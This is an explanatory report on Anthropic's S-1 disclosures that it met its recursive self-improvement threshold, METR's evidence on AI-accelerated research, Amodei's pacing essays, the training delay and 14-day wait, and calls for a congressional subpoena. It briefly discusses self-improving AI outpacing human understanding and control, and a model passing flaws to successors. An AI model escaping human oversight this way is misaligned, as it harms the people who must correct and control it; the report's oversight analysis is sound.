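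The risk can be low even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, its staff have half as long to find and fix problems at each level of capability. This makes a later mistake more likely, but doesn't make the July models dangerous. METR said only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not done so by 15 July.

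### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic changed its position in its S-1, the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the American public. An S-1 describes the company's business and the risks to it. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October and amended it twice, and Zinner compared the three versions.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
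| 2 November | It had already failed once to notice an acceleration until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the last version of its registration statement, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". These statements don't conflict, because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing described where Anthropic thinks its research is heading.

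It makes sense to act on expectations because benchmark scores lag behind research. A model that Anthropic tests in October contains ideas its researchers had months before. Suppose the pace of research rises steadily from its old level in October 2025 to 2.5 times that level a year later, and takes four months to show up in scores. Research reaches double speed in June 2026, but scores don't start rising at double speed until October. Even then, their average pace over the year is only a third above the old level. A company that waited for the yearly average to double would respond long after research had reached double speed.

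Anthropic's forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement would be. The company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and the material it removed from METR's report included forecasts for future models. It told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company had disclosed a major safety judgement in a long financial document.

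The setting may also have affected the judgement. Investors can sue a company for hiding a serious risk, so companies have a reason to disclose even doubtful risks. Some investors, though, might be pleased to learn that Anthropic expects its models to improve much faster. The announcement is good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to state publicly, but it adds little to METR's evidence about the actual pace of improvement.

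### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

On 6 November, when Anthropic was still saying only that it might imminently meet the threshold, Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, which fits the policy's definition of a doubling almost word for word.

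The threshold has other conditions, though, and METR's evidence satisfies some better than others.

| Condition | Evidence that Anthropic had met it | Evidence that it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pace expected without AI | Benchmark scores lag behind research | METR's central figures imply about 1.6 |
| Twice the fastest sustained earlier pace | METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval up to 2.8 | METR compared the pace with an earlier average, not with the fastest stretch |
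| Plausibly due to automation | METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Tadepalli's argument that AI caused less than half |
| Likely to accelerate further | METR found no obvious bottleneck | The recent scores lie close to a straight line |

Cotra's summary of the policy leaves out the first condition, which is the hardest to meet. METR's central figures imply that the pace would have been nearly 1.2 times the old one without AI's extra help, so the actual pace is only about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have expected without AI. For that ratio to reach two, with AI's share of the acceleration still at 80%, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7, close to the top of METR's 95% interval.

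The second condition could also lower the ratio. For example, if the company's fastest run of three generations before AI helped much averaged 18 points a year on its index, rather than the overall average of 15, the recent pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic knows the pace of that run, but METR's published comparison doesn't show it separately.

The automation condition is much easier to meet, because it requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate might qualify. Forecasters disagree most about whether the trend will lead to more acceleration, and a year in which the pace rose once and then held steady would not be enough to settle this.

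METR's central estimates therefore neither show nor rule out that Anthropic had already observed the doubling its policy describes. But the policy also covers an expected doubling, as Cotra mentions in her summary. By early November there were several good reasons to expect one, including the estimate of nearly two, the lack of an obvious bottleneck and the "signs of life" that Anthropic's researchers had reported. On that basis Cotra was probably right, and Anthropic agreed with her four days later.

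The word "expect" is also the weakest part of the definition, because Anthropic doesn't specify how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be. A company that thought a doubling slightly more likely than not by 2030 could say it expected one. This makes it hard to tell why Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November and not in August, when it already thought a more than twofold acceleration was plausible. If Anthropic stated a probability and a date, outsiders could judge its next such decision.

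### Amodei's essays and the training delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began arguing for a slowdown two months before the company declared the threshold met. In an essay of 12 September, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one. METR had by then been working inside Anthropic for a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving independent evaluators the same access as employees.

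Amodei's proposal asked for less than the pause Anthropic had discussed in June. Fortune reported at the time that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions". A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did to a limited extent in November.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said the pause would last until Anthropic had better filters against misuse. He also announced two measures that affect research directly. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before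 using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The pause on releases does the least to slow AI's contribution to research, because Anthropic can use a model internally without releasing it. The pause protects the public from misuse, but a long one would widen the gap between the models that outsiders can test and those that help build their successors.

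In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is probably small partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. By January its researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, so the delayed model should be better than the one they would have started training in November. Other companies can also continue their work as before.

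This estimate covers only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Six weeks of security work could still be worth much more than a three-day delay if it kept a foreign government from stealing the next model. But one company delaying one training run does little to slow overall progress. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposed limit on every company's compute for capabilities would add about a year of delay.

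The 14-day wait is a small step, but it addresses the feedback loop that concerns METR more directly. It gives staff two weeks to test a model before it helps build the next one, so they might catch a flaw before the model could pass it on. The amount of progress lost depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it would make research 10% faster than the old model does, Anthropic loses about 1.4 days of progress at the old pace. If it would double the pace, Anthropic loses 14 days. The wait would therefore slow Anthropic most if its models began to accelerate research sharply, which is also when the company would have the strongest reason to abandon the experiment.

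### The charge that Anthropic warns while racing

Critics say Anthropic's warnings don't match its conduct. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the nonprofit accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development.

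The prospectus gives the critics some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also reported compute commitments of $895.4 billion. Short-term compute alone cost $5 billion in the third quarter and turned a profit into a loss. Some of this compute serves customers, so the totals don't show how much Anthropic spends on building stronger models.

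The training delay came a month after Mowshowitz wrote and shows that Anthropic will do at least a little on its own. Anthropic's general answer to the criticism, given in its policy, is that if one developer paused while others kept training without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings when Chan and Huamani asked.

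Critics can cite the estimate of two to three days as evidence that the delay is a token gesture, and Anthropic can cite it as evidence that slowing down alone accomplishes little. The disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the company is. If its rivals would reach the same capabilities a few weeks later, a long pause would gain the world only those weeks. If Anthropic has a substantial lead, it has room to slow down much more, and its own policy might even require it to. Anthropic censored METR's report on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that it knows some things its rivals don't. But a few useful methods don't guarantee a secure lead, and the evidence that would help outsiders judge the size of that lead is confidential.

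### The proposal to subpoena the evidence

Congress could get that evidence by subpoenaing Anthropic, as Kelsey Piper has proposed. A subpoena would legally require the company to hand over documents or testify. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know and really think about the subject. That could include the estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts behind the announcement of 10 November.

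Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions applies to publishing the evidence, but not necessarily to showing it to a congressional committee in private. A leak could still help competitors. The committee would also need expert advisers, because METR found that much of the material had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers still couldn't check the conclusions unless Congress released some of the evidence.

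Outside review under Anthropic's own policy would be less confrontational than a congressional subpoena. Reviewers would receive nearly complete risk reports and could publicly disagree with the company's reasoning and redactions without disclosing its secrets. But Anthropic can change the policy, and it selects the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. A subpoena would not depend on Anthropic's consent. If Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, however, it would single out a company that had given METR unprecedented access, and other companies might let evaluators see less as a result. Congress could reduce this problem by demanding the same records from OpenAI and Google, which would also help show how large Anthropic's lead is.
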